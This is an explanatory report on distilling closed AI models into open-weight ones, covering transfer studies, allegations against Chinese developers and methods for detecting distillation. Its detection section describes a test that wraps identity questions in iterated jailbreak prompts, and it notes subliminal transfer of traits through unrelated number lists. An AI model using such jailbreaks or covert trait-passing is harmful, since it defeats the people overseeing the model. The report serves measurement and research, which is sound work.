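Comparing scores from different papers requires some caution. Guha and colleagues tested DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student and got 33.2% on GPQA, where DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. Differences that large from testing method alone could hide most of the gains in this field or be mistaken for them, so comparisons within one paper are safer.

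### Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

A student that has learned to reason should cope when the task changes, while one that has only learned to reproduce a pattern should fail. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) on this point, using an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama that can read images.

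One of the paper's tasks is a card game in which the model must combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the new rule. The model's success rate under that rule was 11.5% before training, 15.0% after reinforcement learning and 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning. In a navigation task, the model trained on giving directions by compass point and was tested on using "left" and "right". It got 80.8% of steps correct in the test before training, 91.8% after reinforcement learning and 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning.

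This would be a problem for distillation, which is mostly fine-tuning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found similar evidence with more ordinary tests. In both a survey of existing models and a controlled experiment with mathematics questions, models trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains into other subjects, while most fine-tuned models did not.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) came to almost the opposite view of the two methods in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They let each model attempt a problem up to hundreds of times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about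 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its reinforcement-trained version did. Reinforcement learning had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, without enabling it to solve new ones. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, by contrast, solved considerably more problems than its base model however many attempts each had. Yue and colleagues inferred that distillation gives the student new ways of reasoning.

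The two findings are compatible because they concern different abilities. Chu and colleagues changed the rules after training, while Yue and colleagues counted how many problems of a familiar kind a model could ever solve. A student might learn to solve more mathematics problems and still do poorly when a rule changes. If the strongest open models had this weakness, they should score lower on private tests of unusual tasks.

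The distillation half of Yue and colleagues' argument is based on a single student trained on 800,000 examples, so it doesn't contradict the suggestion that a thousand traces mainly activate existing ability. Their claim about reinforcement learning also doesn't hold for every task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning in mathematics raised the share of problems in BoxNet, a puzzle task, that a Qwen model could solve within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On most of their mathematics tests, though, they found the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues.

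If traces only activate an ability that a base model already has, an open developer could probably reach the same point through its own reinforcement learning, and the teacher saves it time and money. If traces add abilities that the developer's own training would not have reached, the measured lag understates its method gap. DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion parameters favours the second possibility for small models, at least with the reinforcement learning available in early 2025.

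### Short training can hide transfer

Chu and colleagues fine-tuned without long reasoning traces, and other studies that found poor transfer trained only briefly. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether these choices explained the poor transfer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with reasoning traces from the larger Qwen3-32B, then tested it on programming, science and other subjects outside the training data.

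After one pass through the data, the student showed the familiar pattern of much better mathematics, little gain elsewhere and some losses. Over eight passes, its scores on other subjects typically fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. While scores were down, the student wrote very long answers and repeatedly tried approaches that led nowhere. Later its answers became shorter and more accurate, with more checking. The improvement seems to come from repetition. For the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000.

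The newest comparison is less encouraging. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 40,000 mathematics traces, also from Qwen3-32B. Their Qwen student improved on some tests of knowledge and planning but got worse in most other areas, and their student from Google's Gemma family got worse at everything outside mathematics. But they trained for only one and a half passes through the data, about 120 updates, compared with Ren and colleagues' 640, so they may have stopped during the dip. Ren and colleagues did see a larger Gemma model improve substantially late in training. That was a base model, though, and Cheng and colleagues' Gemma had already been tuned as a chatbot, so the result doesn't settle whether longer training would have helped theirs.

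Cheng and colleagues also suggest why fine-tuning should be more fragile than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens every approach of the model's own that works, whereas fine-tuning strengthens only the one the teacher used, and weakens others. If a new task needs an approach the teacher never showed, the student may have lost it. Their mathematical version of this argument relies on a much simplified model of training, but it accounts for the difference between their two students. Qwen3-32B probably solves problems more like another Qwen model than like a Gemma model, so the Qwen student had less to unlearn.

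### The conditions for transfer

The evidence is clearest for **visible reasoning**. Ren and colleagues repeated their experiment without the reasoning traces, keeping the same questions and the same teacher's final step-by-step summaries and answers. They also tried traces from Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The table shows the 14-billion-parameter student's results in per cent. The last column is IFEval, a test of following instructions about the form of an answer.

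| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same mathematics, traces deleted | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Countdown with traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Without the traces, the student gained 2 points on AIME instead of 51, and 4 on GPQA instead of 19. But it did better at following instructions, and a separate model rated its open-ended answers higher. Gudibande and colleagues similarly found with ChatGPT that final answers mostly teach a student what a good answer looks like. Traces from Countdown, a number game that contains no science, still raised the science score by 9 points, presumably because the student picked up habits such as checking a result and backing out of a dead end.

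Training on reasoning traces can also make a developer's own reinforcement learning more effective. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with very few problems or unreliable rewards. The reinforcement learning brought substantial gains on other tests only when the model had first trained on visible reasoning. Fine-tuning on the same kind of data without the reasoning did not have this effect. Some of the improvement a developer attributes to its own reinforcement learning may therefore depend on earlier distillation.

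Closed developers that hide their models' reasoning traces withhold the most useful part of the output in these experiments. Hiding traces gives less protection for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, because a customer whose computer runs the commands can see each command and edit even if the reasoning between them stays hidden. Ren and colleagues' tests do not show how much a student could learn from such a record.

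**The strength of the base model** determines how much a student learns from the same traces. After training on mathematics traces, Ren and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter Qwen gained 18 points on LiveCodeBench, while the 8-billion-parameter version gained 2. Even smaller models improved little or got worse, even in mathematics, and tended to imitate the length of the teacher's reasoning but not its usefulness. Size is not the only factor, since InternLM2.5, an older model with 20 billion parameters, rose only from 1.7% to 16.7% on AIME. Distillation therefore helps already capable developers most, because base models come from expensive pretraining that a teacher's answers cannot replace.

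A stronger model is not always a better teacher. Guha and colleagues found that, when trained on the same questions, students of QwQ-32B averaged 71.6% on mathematics and students of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 64.8%, although R1 outperformed QwQ-32B on several of their benchmarks, by 23 points in one case. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that students trained on R1's traces fit them more easily than students trained on traces from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, but generalised notably worse.

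**The coverage of the data** matters most for knowledge and specialised skills. When Guha and colleagues trained a student only on mathematics traces from R1, its average on science tests rose from 29% to 47%, but its average on programming fell from 17% to 15%. A stronger student that Ren and colleagues trained on mathematics alone did improve at programming, from 37.5% to 55.1%. With programming traces, it reached 66.9%. Reasoning habits can therefore transfer between subjects, but examples from the subject itself still help.

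Factual knowledge seems to transfer least from teacher to student. Neither 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversation nor 1.2 million reasoning traces gave a small model the knowledge it lacked for questions outside the training data. But a developer can choose what to ask a teacher, and training on 6,000 questions that Gudibande and colleagues modelled on one benchmark closed much of the gap on that benchmark. Distillation should therefore inflate open models' scores most on the kinds of problem their developers thought to ask about, most likely mathematics and programming, and least on obscure knowledge.

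## Which open models are said to have been trained on closed models' outputs?

Anthropic has accused seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. The accused companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM. But few of the accusations name a released model. The accompanying figures are counts of requests to a closed model, so they don't show how much text a developer then trained on.

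Correcting the measured lag would require knowing each model's *exposure*, or how much it trained on closed models' outputs, directly or indirectly, with or without permission. Answers that a developer bought under its own name can raise its model's scores as much as answers it got through fraudulent accounts, so the legal dispute and the measurement problem only partly overlap.

Most of the evidence about which open models were trained on closed models' outputs consists of allegations by people outside the companies that trained them. Developers have also made a few admissions. Research papers and other documents give the most precise evidence, but they mostly describe research models that don't affect the reported lag.

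### DeepSeek-R1

The first prominent allegations followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. OpenAI said that it and its partner Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling OpenAI's models. DeepSeek was among the companies OpenAI was looking into, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*.

Later summaries stated the claim more firmly. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have claimed R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT. The two companies could see only which accounts sent requests and the replies they received, not whether DeepSeek trained any of its models on those replies, or which ones.

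In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, along with the referees' questions and DeepSeek's answers. DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It said that the pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model from which it built R1, came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it had not deliberately added text from OpenAI's models. But it also said that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have acquired knowledge from them indirectly.

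DeepSeek denies direct exposure to OpenAI's outputs but admits possible second-hand exposure through web text. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek knows what it trained on, but it has an obvious interest in the answer, and outsiders can't check it without the data. DeepSeek didn't estimate how much of the web text came from OpenAI's models. Any developer that collects recent web pages, open or closed, faces the same problem.

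One technical point in DeepSeek's favour is that OpenAI hid the reasoning traces of o1, the obvious teacher for R1, from customers. Ren and colleagues found that student models learned little mathematics from final answers without reasoning traces. Copying o1 would therefore have been harder than copying a model with visible reasoning, though OpenAI's models could still have helped with other parts of the training.

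Critics have read DeepSeek's paper as an admission that it trained R1 on a closed model's outputs. In written testimony for a House committee hearing in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood called R1 the result of the first highly publicised distillation attack and noted that DeepSeek's paper describes using external data to improve the model. That description does not amount to an admission, because the external data could have come from human writers or another open-weight model.

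FDD also says some AI developers claimed that an updated R1, released in mid-2025, was trained on outputs from Google's Gemini. Developers outside Google and DeepSeek can't see Gemini's traffic or R1's training data, so they have to base such claims on how the finished model behaves.

### OpenAI's memo to Congress

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House of Representatives' select committee on China a memo alleging that DeepSeek was using outputs from leading American models to train R1's successor. OpenAI had begun raising the subject privately soon after R1 came out, according to Taipei Times (2026).

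Besides describing traffic, OpenAI said in the memo that it knew DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation, as quoted by The News. If that is right, OpenAI had evidence of what the employees intended to do with the outputs, but the claim would not show how much of the material DeepSeek kept or what effect it had. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

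OpenAI's claim about other Chinese companies and university laboratories was weaker. It said they were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for creating competitors through distillation, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). OpenAI inferred this from the kind of requests they sent, but a university group studying how models reason might send very similar ones.

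### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and Claude's reply) to three developers: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best-known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the total.

Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with its public product plans. This is fairly strong evidence of who sent the requests. The evidence of the senders' purpose came from the requests' huge volume, repetitive patterns and concentration on programming,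 reasoning and the use of software tools.

In a June letter to American senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude through 28.8 million exchanges, using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The campaign allegedly ran from 22 April to 5 June (*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

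Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported even larger figures in September. The table compares them with the earlier ones. All the figures are minimums, and each daily average is the total divided by the number of days in the stated period.

| Developer and its models | Earlier count | September 2026 count | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
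| Alibaba (Qwen) | 28.8 million | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | none | – | – |

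The totals cover different periods, so they don't reliably show who used Claude most intensively. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged more than three times as many exchanges per day. The two Alibaba counts overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

Alibaba's figure may have grown because its use increased or because Anthropic traced more accounts to it over the summer. The June count averages 640,000 exchanges a day. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, which is about 2.2 million a day and more than triple the earlier rate. If Anthropic instead traced more accounts to Alibaba, the June figure was too low. Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day, which fits either explanation.

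### What an exchange was for

By Anthropic's account, many of these exchanges did not become training examples. It says Z.ai used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up Claude reasoning traces it had already collected. DeepSeek's requests in the February count included grading other answers and rewriting politically sensitive ones. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Such help can improve a model, but it is closer to using a good programming assistant than to copying answers. Closed developers use their own models the same way.

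Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot over ten days. It says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and used them for training, so it is unclear how many were used only to answer customers.

If this allegation is true, a closed model could also affect the measured lag even without training on its outputs. An evaluator who tested an open-weight model through its developer's service might have received some of Claude's answers and credited them to the open-weight model. Evaluators can rule this out by running the downloaded weights on their own computers.

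The counts could also underestimate exposure. They cover only Claude, and only the traffic that Anthropic detected. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on conversations with Claude bought from data vendors. A provider sees such a conversation when it happens but has no obvious way to know that a developer will buy it later. Attributing traffic to a particular developer is also uncertain, since some accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

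### The models that Anthropic named

The September report says Alibaba converted reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 into data for supervised fine-tuning, and used it to distil Claude's abilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Of all the public allegations, this one comes closest to providing the information needed to correct measurements of the gap, because it identifies the teacher and student models and the stage of training.

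Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows which version of Qwen was trained on Claude's replies, and traffic alone would not show this. It may have seen more than usual, because developers also used Claude to write and run their training software. Anthropic says SenseTime had Claude launch and monitor training runs, and requests like those could reveal a lot about the data. But it has not published such evidence for Qwen or said how many examples Alibaba used. Each Qwen version also usually includes several models, some of them closed, and Anthropic doesn't say which of them it means.

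The evidence linking GLM-5.3 to closed models' outputs is mostly timing. Anthropic says that before the model's release, Z.ai wrote security challenges based on public lists of software vulnerabilities, collected solutions from another American company's best model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade those solutions. Barry's measurement of the cybersecurity lag with GLM-5.3 depends on the same skills, but Anthropic does not claim that the solutions were used to train the released model.

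Anthropic names one version of Xiaomi's MiMo, MiMo-V2-Pro, but does not say that this version was trained on Claude's outputs. It suspects that Xiaomi offered the model free to collect developers' conversations, which Xiaomi then replayed through Claude to produce training data for later models. Anthropic names no version of Kimi or of MiniMax's models, though it said in February that it had caught MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training.

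### Anthropic's interest, and the replies

Anthropic has commercial reasons to publicise distillation. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when it accused Alibaba, and *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) linked the dispute to how well Anthropic can defend its lead. The more easily rivals can copy Claude, the less that lead is worth to investors. An accusation that helps Anthropic's case in Washington could therefore reduce what investors will pay for its shares, so its self-interest doesn't only favour exaggeration.

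Some people were sceptical of the February figures. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against the three companies, and critics pointed to its own $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement doesn't affect whether the counts are right. The lack of lawsuits matters more, because a court might have made the parties produce evidence about what went into training. SCSP, which favours stronger measures against distillation, labels Anthropic's earlier counts as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

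Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper covered the June accusation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead cites Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who defended distillation more than he denied that Alibaba had engaged in it. Tian called it a widely used technique for compressing models and described the accusation as an attempt to hold back Chinese technology.

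A Chinese commentator made a more specific objection in Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), whose title calls the founders of Chinese AI companies politically foolish. The commentator argues that Anthropic used the label "distillation attack" for three different things: breach of contract, fraudulent accounts and the forwarding of users' requests. The distinction also matters for measurement, because only training on the outputs affects a student model's scores. The same article says ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, forbade distillation because it had learned from TikTok's troubles how such disputes can escalate. But it warns that a company that bans distillation outright gives up a way of catching up, which implies that distillation has benefited the companies that use it.

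### What governments have said

The White House memorandum of April 2026 named China among the foreign actors running distillation campaigns, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) attributes this account to unnamed people familiar with the talks.

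In a public advisory on 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the accusation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

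The advisory is not clearly independent confirmation of Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims. Security agencies can learn things that providers and journalists cannot, for example from intercepted communications, but they can also rely on what American companies tell them, and readers cannot tell how much of the advisory comes from each source. The ministry's blanket denial is no easier to check, and it is hard to reconcile with the response of the officials in Chengdu, who defended the technique without denying its use.

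Unnamed sources disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### What Chinese documents record

For the same article, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Such documents can contain details of the training that a provider cannot see, because the people who did the training describe it themselves.

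The most precise example is a November 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which specifies the teacher model, the student model and the amount of data. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Qwen2.5-72B. Because they trained their own modified copy of Qwen, the paper doesn't show what data Alibaba used to train the original.

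The researchers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on advances by the companies that own the teacher models. This danger comes from a gap in methods, which test scores do not reveal.

In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. This shows that people at Alibaba trained Qwen models on a closed competitor's outputs, at least for research, but not that the material went into the Qwen models Alibaba released to the public, let alone its strongest ones. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions.

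In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and training a smaller model to do the planning. GPT-4o was almost two years old by then and well behind the best closed models. Training on its outputs could help a small specialised model, but it could hardly have brought a leading open-weight model close to the frontier.

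Published papers are a biased sample, because researchers have little reason to hide an experiment with a few thousand answers, while a company that broke a provider's terms to train its main product has good reason to keep quiet. The collection also covers much more than the competition for the best model. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but they do not tell companies to use American models as teachers. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), concerns defence systems, which do not appear in comparisons of open and closed models.

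Open developers outside China distil too. CNAS gives the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 as an example. A complete estimate of exposure would have to include such models and separate closed teachers from open-weight ones.

### From requests to released models

The table lists the models for which somebody has named a closed teacher in the allegations and documents above.

| Student | Closed teacher | Kind of evidence | Amount used in training |
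|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI's models | Allegation; DeepSeek denies copying reasoning but admits possible exposure through web pages | Unknown |
| R1's mid-2025 update | Gemini | Allegation by outside developers | Unknown |
| Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Allegation by Anthropic | Unknown |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model | Allegation by Anthropic, with a link based on timing | Unknown |
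| Smaller Qwen models in Alibaba's paper | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Document | Not given by Reuters |
| Qwen2.5-72B, as modified in Shanghai | o1 | Document | 10,750 examples |

Only the row for a university experiment has a figure. Converting a provider's count of exchanges into a similar figure for Qwen or Kimi would require information that only the developers have. An exchange can be a single line or a long programming session, so the count doesn't determine the number of tokens. Developers also discard many of the answers they collect, and may use the rest in one training stage or several. Some may go into experimental models that are never released.

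In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. Toner wrote that public information does not make clear how much this contributes to their progress, but thought it unlikely to be the main factor. This assessment is about right. Anthropic's September report has since added much larger counts and named three Qwen versions, but it gives no amounts of training data.

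The missing evidence matters most for the models that determine the headline lag. Anthropic's count for Moonshot covers May to July 2026. The Claude outputs that Moonshot allegedly collected in those months could have gone into training Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, both or neither.

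## Can a finished model reveal what it was trained on?

Providers' traffic records don't show what happens to a reply after it is sent, so researchers have also looked for evidence of distillation in finished models. Training on another model's outputs changes how a student writes, and outsiders can study its answers. Current tests can sometimes show that a model learned from a particular teacher, but they reveal little about how much of the teacher's text went into it and almost nothing about how much that text raised its scores. Correcting the measured lag requires an estimate of that increase.

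### Models that claim to be another model

Some open-weight models answer that they are Claude or ChatGPT when users ask who they are. Lambert attributes this to supervised fine-tuning. A student model that learns to predict its teacher's text token by token also learns the phrases that recur in it, including the teacher's name.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, turned this clue into a measurement called Identity Consistency Evaluation. They ask a model questions such as which company developed it and where its team works. A program wraps the questions in jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its usual instructions, and keeps varying the jailbreaks that work. GPT-4o mini then checks the answers against the facts about the model. The loose score is the share of attempts that produce any contradiction. The strict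 score counts only false claims to be a ChatGPT or Claude model, or to come from OpenAI or Anthropic. The hard score counts those claims only when the prompt contained none of those four names.

Of the eight models tested, GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. DeepSeek-V3 had a loose score of 34%, a strict score of 25% and a hard score of 7%. The fall from 25% to 7% suggests that most of its false claims were replies to prompts that already mentioned a name. Qwen-Max, a closed Alibaba model, also had a strict score of 25%, and about a third of the answers counted in that score referred to Claude. It often declined to play a character and then introduced itself as Claude.

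Jailbreaks can also cause false positives, because a model asked to play ChatGPT may correctly say, in character, that OpenAI made it. When Lee and colleagues checked samples by hand for four of the models, 10% to 22% of the loose positives were wrong, compared with at most 4% of the strict ones. The strict score is therefore a fairly reliable count of false claims, but it is harder to tell where those claims come from.

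Base models scored much higher than versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The strict score was 21% for the base version of Qwen2.5-72B and zero for the fine-tuned version. For Llama 3.1-70B, the scores were 29% and 8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more distilled, but that can't be right if distillation means exposure to another model's outputs, since the fine-tuned version had all of the base model's training and more. Fine-tuning probably taught the models their proper names, which hid the evidence. Llama's base model also scored higher than DeepSeek-V3. Web pages containing ChatGPT's answers could explain this without any deliberate distillation, and Lee and colleagues offer that explanation for a Qwen base model.

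The test also misses models that were trained on another model's outputs. Microsoft openly used GPT models' outputs to train Phi-4, yet Phi-4 did not get the highest score. Its responses mostly named Microsoft as its developer, sometimes together with OpenAI, presumably because Microsoft had edited the relevant training data.

### Similar answers

For their other measure, Response Similarity Evaluation, Lee and colleagues give the same prompts to a model and to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The prompts cover general requests, mathematics and users' conversations. A judge model compares the two answers' style, logical structure and content, then rates their overall similarity from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings beside the results of the identity test.

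| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o | Strict identity score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct | 3.63 | 8% |
| Doubao-Pro-32k | 3.72 | Almost none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 | Almost none |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 | Low |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.90 | Not tested |
| GLM-4-Plus | 4.05 | Among the highest |
| Phi-4 | 4.05 | Below the highest |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 4.14 | 0% |
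| Qwen-Max | 4.17 | 25% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.24 | Not tested |

Qwen-Max resembled GPT-4o almost as closely as an earlier version of GPT-4o did. Lee and colleagues conclude that most well-known models show a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini as exceptions. But models can give similar answers because the answers are correct, or because their developers trained them to please the same kind of user.

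DeepSeek's six distilled models provide a check on this measure because they are known to have been trained on R1's outputs. With R1 as the reference, they scored 3.2 to 3.8 on mathematics problems. With OpenAI's o1-preview as the reference, R1 scored 4.7 and a Gemini reasoning model scored 4.4. By this measure, Google's model is more closely related to o1-preview than any of the distilled models is to R1, so the measure seems to depend heavily on something other than whether one model was trained on another's outputs.

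### Telling models apart by their text

A trained classifier detects much finer differences. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Accuracy stayed above 91% when another model paraphrased the answers or translated them into Chinese, but fell to 58% when the model summarised them. In a similar test with four open-weight models, asking for short answers lowered accuracy only from 96% to 93%, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91%.

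A model trained on another model's answers picks up that model's habits. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they trained Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

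Running a suspected student's answers through such a classifier doesn't reliably identify its teacher. Sun and colleagues tried something close to this, leaving one model at a time out of the classifier's training. With Grok left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. This shows only that ChatGPT was the nearest match among the models the classifier was trained to recognize. With ChatGPT left out, it attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, which would wrongly suggest that Phi-4 was the teacher rather than the student. Similar answers don't show which model learned from the other, and both may have learned from a third.

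### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, developed a better test of descent, which looks for a change between a model and an earlier one from the same family. They collect several candidate teachers' answers to the same questions and measure how well each of the two models predicts them. For question $x$ and answer $y$, the score is

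$$\ell_R(x,y) - \ell_S(x,y)$$

where $\ell_S$ is the suspected student's average loss per token (lower means better prediction) and $\ell_R$ is the earlier model's. The candidate with the highest average score is the likeliest teacher.

Suppose the loss on R1's answers fell from 1.2 in the earlier model to 0.9 in the new one, while the loss on Llama's answers fell from 0.80 to 0.75. The new model still predicts Llama's answers better, perhaps because they are simpler, but its much larger improvement on R1's answers suggests that it was trained on R1's outputs.

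In laboratory tests with 19 students and four candidate teachers, the method picked the right teacher every time. Without the earlier model for comparison, it was wrong for every student of two of the three teachers. The method also picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven released models known to have learned from it.

It is harder to tell whether the teacher is among the candidates at all. Rawat and colleagues name the top candidate as the teacher only if it beats the runner-up by a minimum margin. When they set the margin using other R1 students, the test correctly identified the teacher of six of the seven released models and produced no false positives when R1 was missing from the list. With the margin set using other teachers' students, accuracy on the laboratory models fell to 60.5%, and the test produced a false positive in 5 of the 19 cases where the true teacher was missing.

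A bigger problem for closed teachers is that the method depends on reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, the method's success rate on R1's students fell from 100% to zero. A closed developer could instead plant a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in its model's word choices, and look for it in other models. At a strict threshold, *Watermark Basins* (2026) detected 45% of students trained on watermarked text, compared with 1.3% for an existing method. But watermarking can't help with text the teacher produced before its developer added the watermark.

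Rawat and colleagues also applied their method to models with disputed origins. When they compared DeepSeek-R1 with an older DeepSeek model, o1 was among the top candidates for R1's teacher. R1 also used unusual characters frequently, as o1 and o3 do. Student models trained on o1's answers in the laboratory had picked up the same pattern, but three Gemma models with no expected link to o1 also showed a weaker form of it.

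This is evidence of exposure to OpenAI's outputs, but it doesn't refute DeepSeek's denial. The comparison covers everything that changed since the older model, including the newer web pages DeepSeek trained on. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary. OpenAI employs one of them and helped fund the work.

Their result for OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, shows why these rankings need careful interpretation. The method ranked R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview as its most likely teachers. No suitable predecessor was available, so the team used the much older GPT-2 XL and considers the result highly uncertain. R1 and QwQ may also have learned from o1, in which case they and gpt-oss could share habits that came from OpenAI's models.

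### Inherited traits

A student model can pick up its teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love a particular animal and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained only on those lists came to prefer the same animal. Graphcore Research's *Subliminal Learning* describes a control in which the student trained on numbers from a model that wasn't given that instruction. This ruled out number lists in general as the cause.

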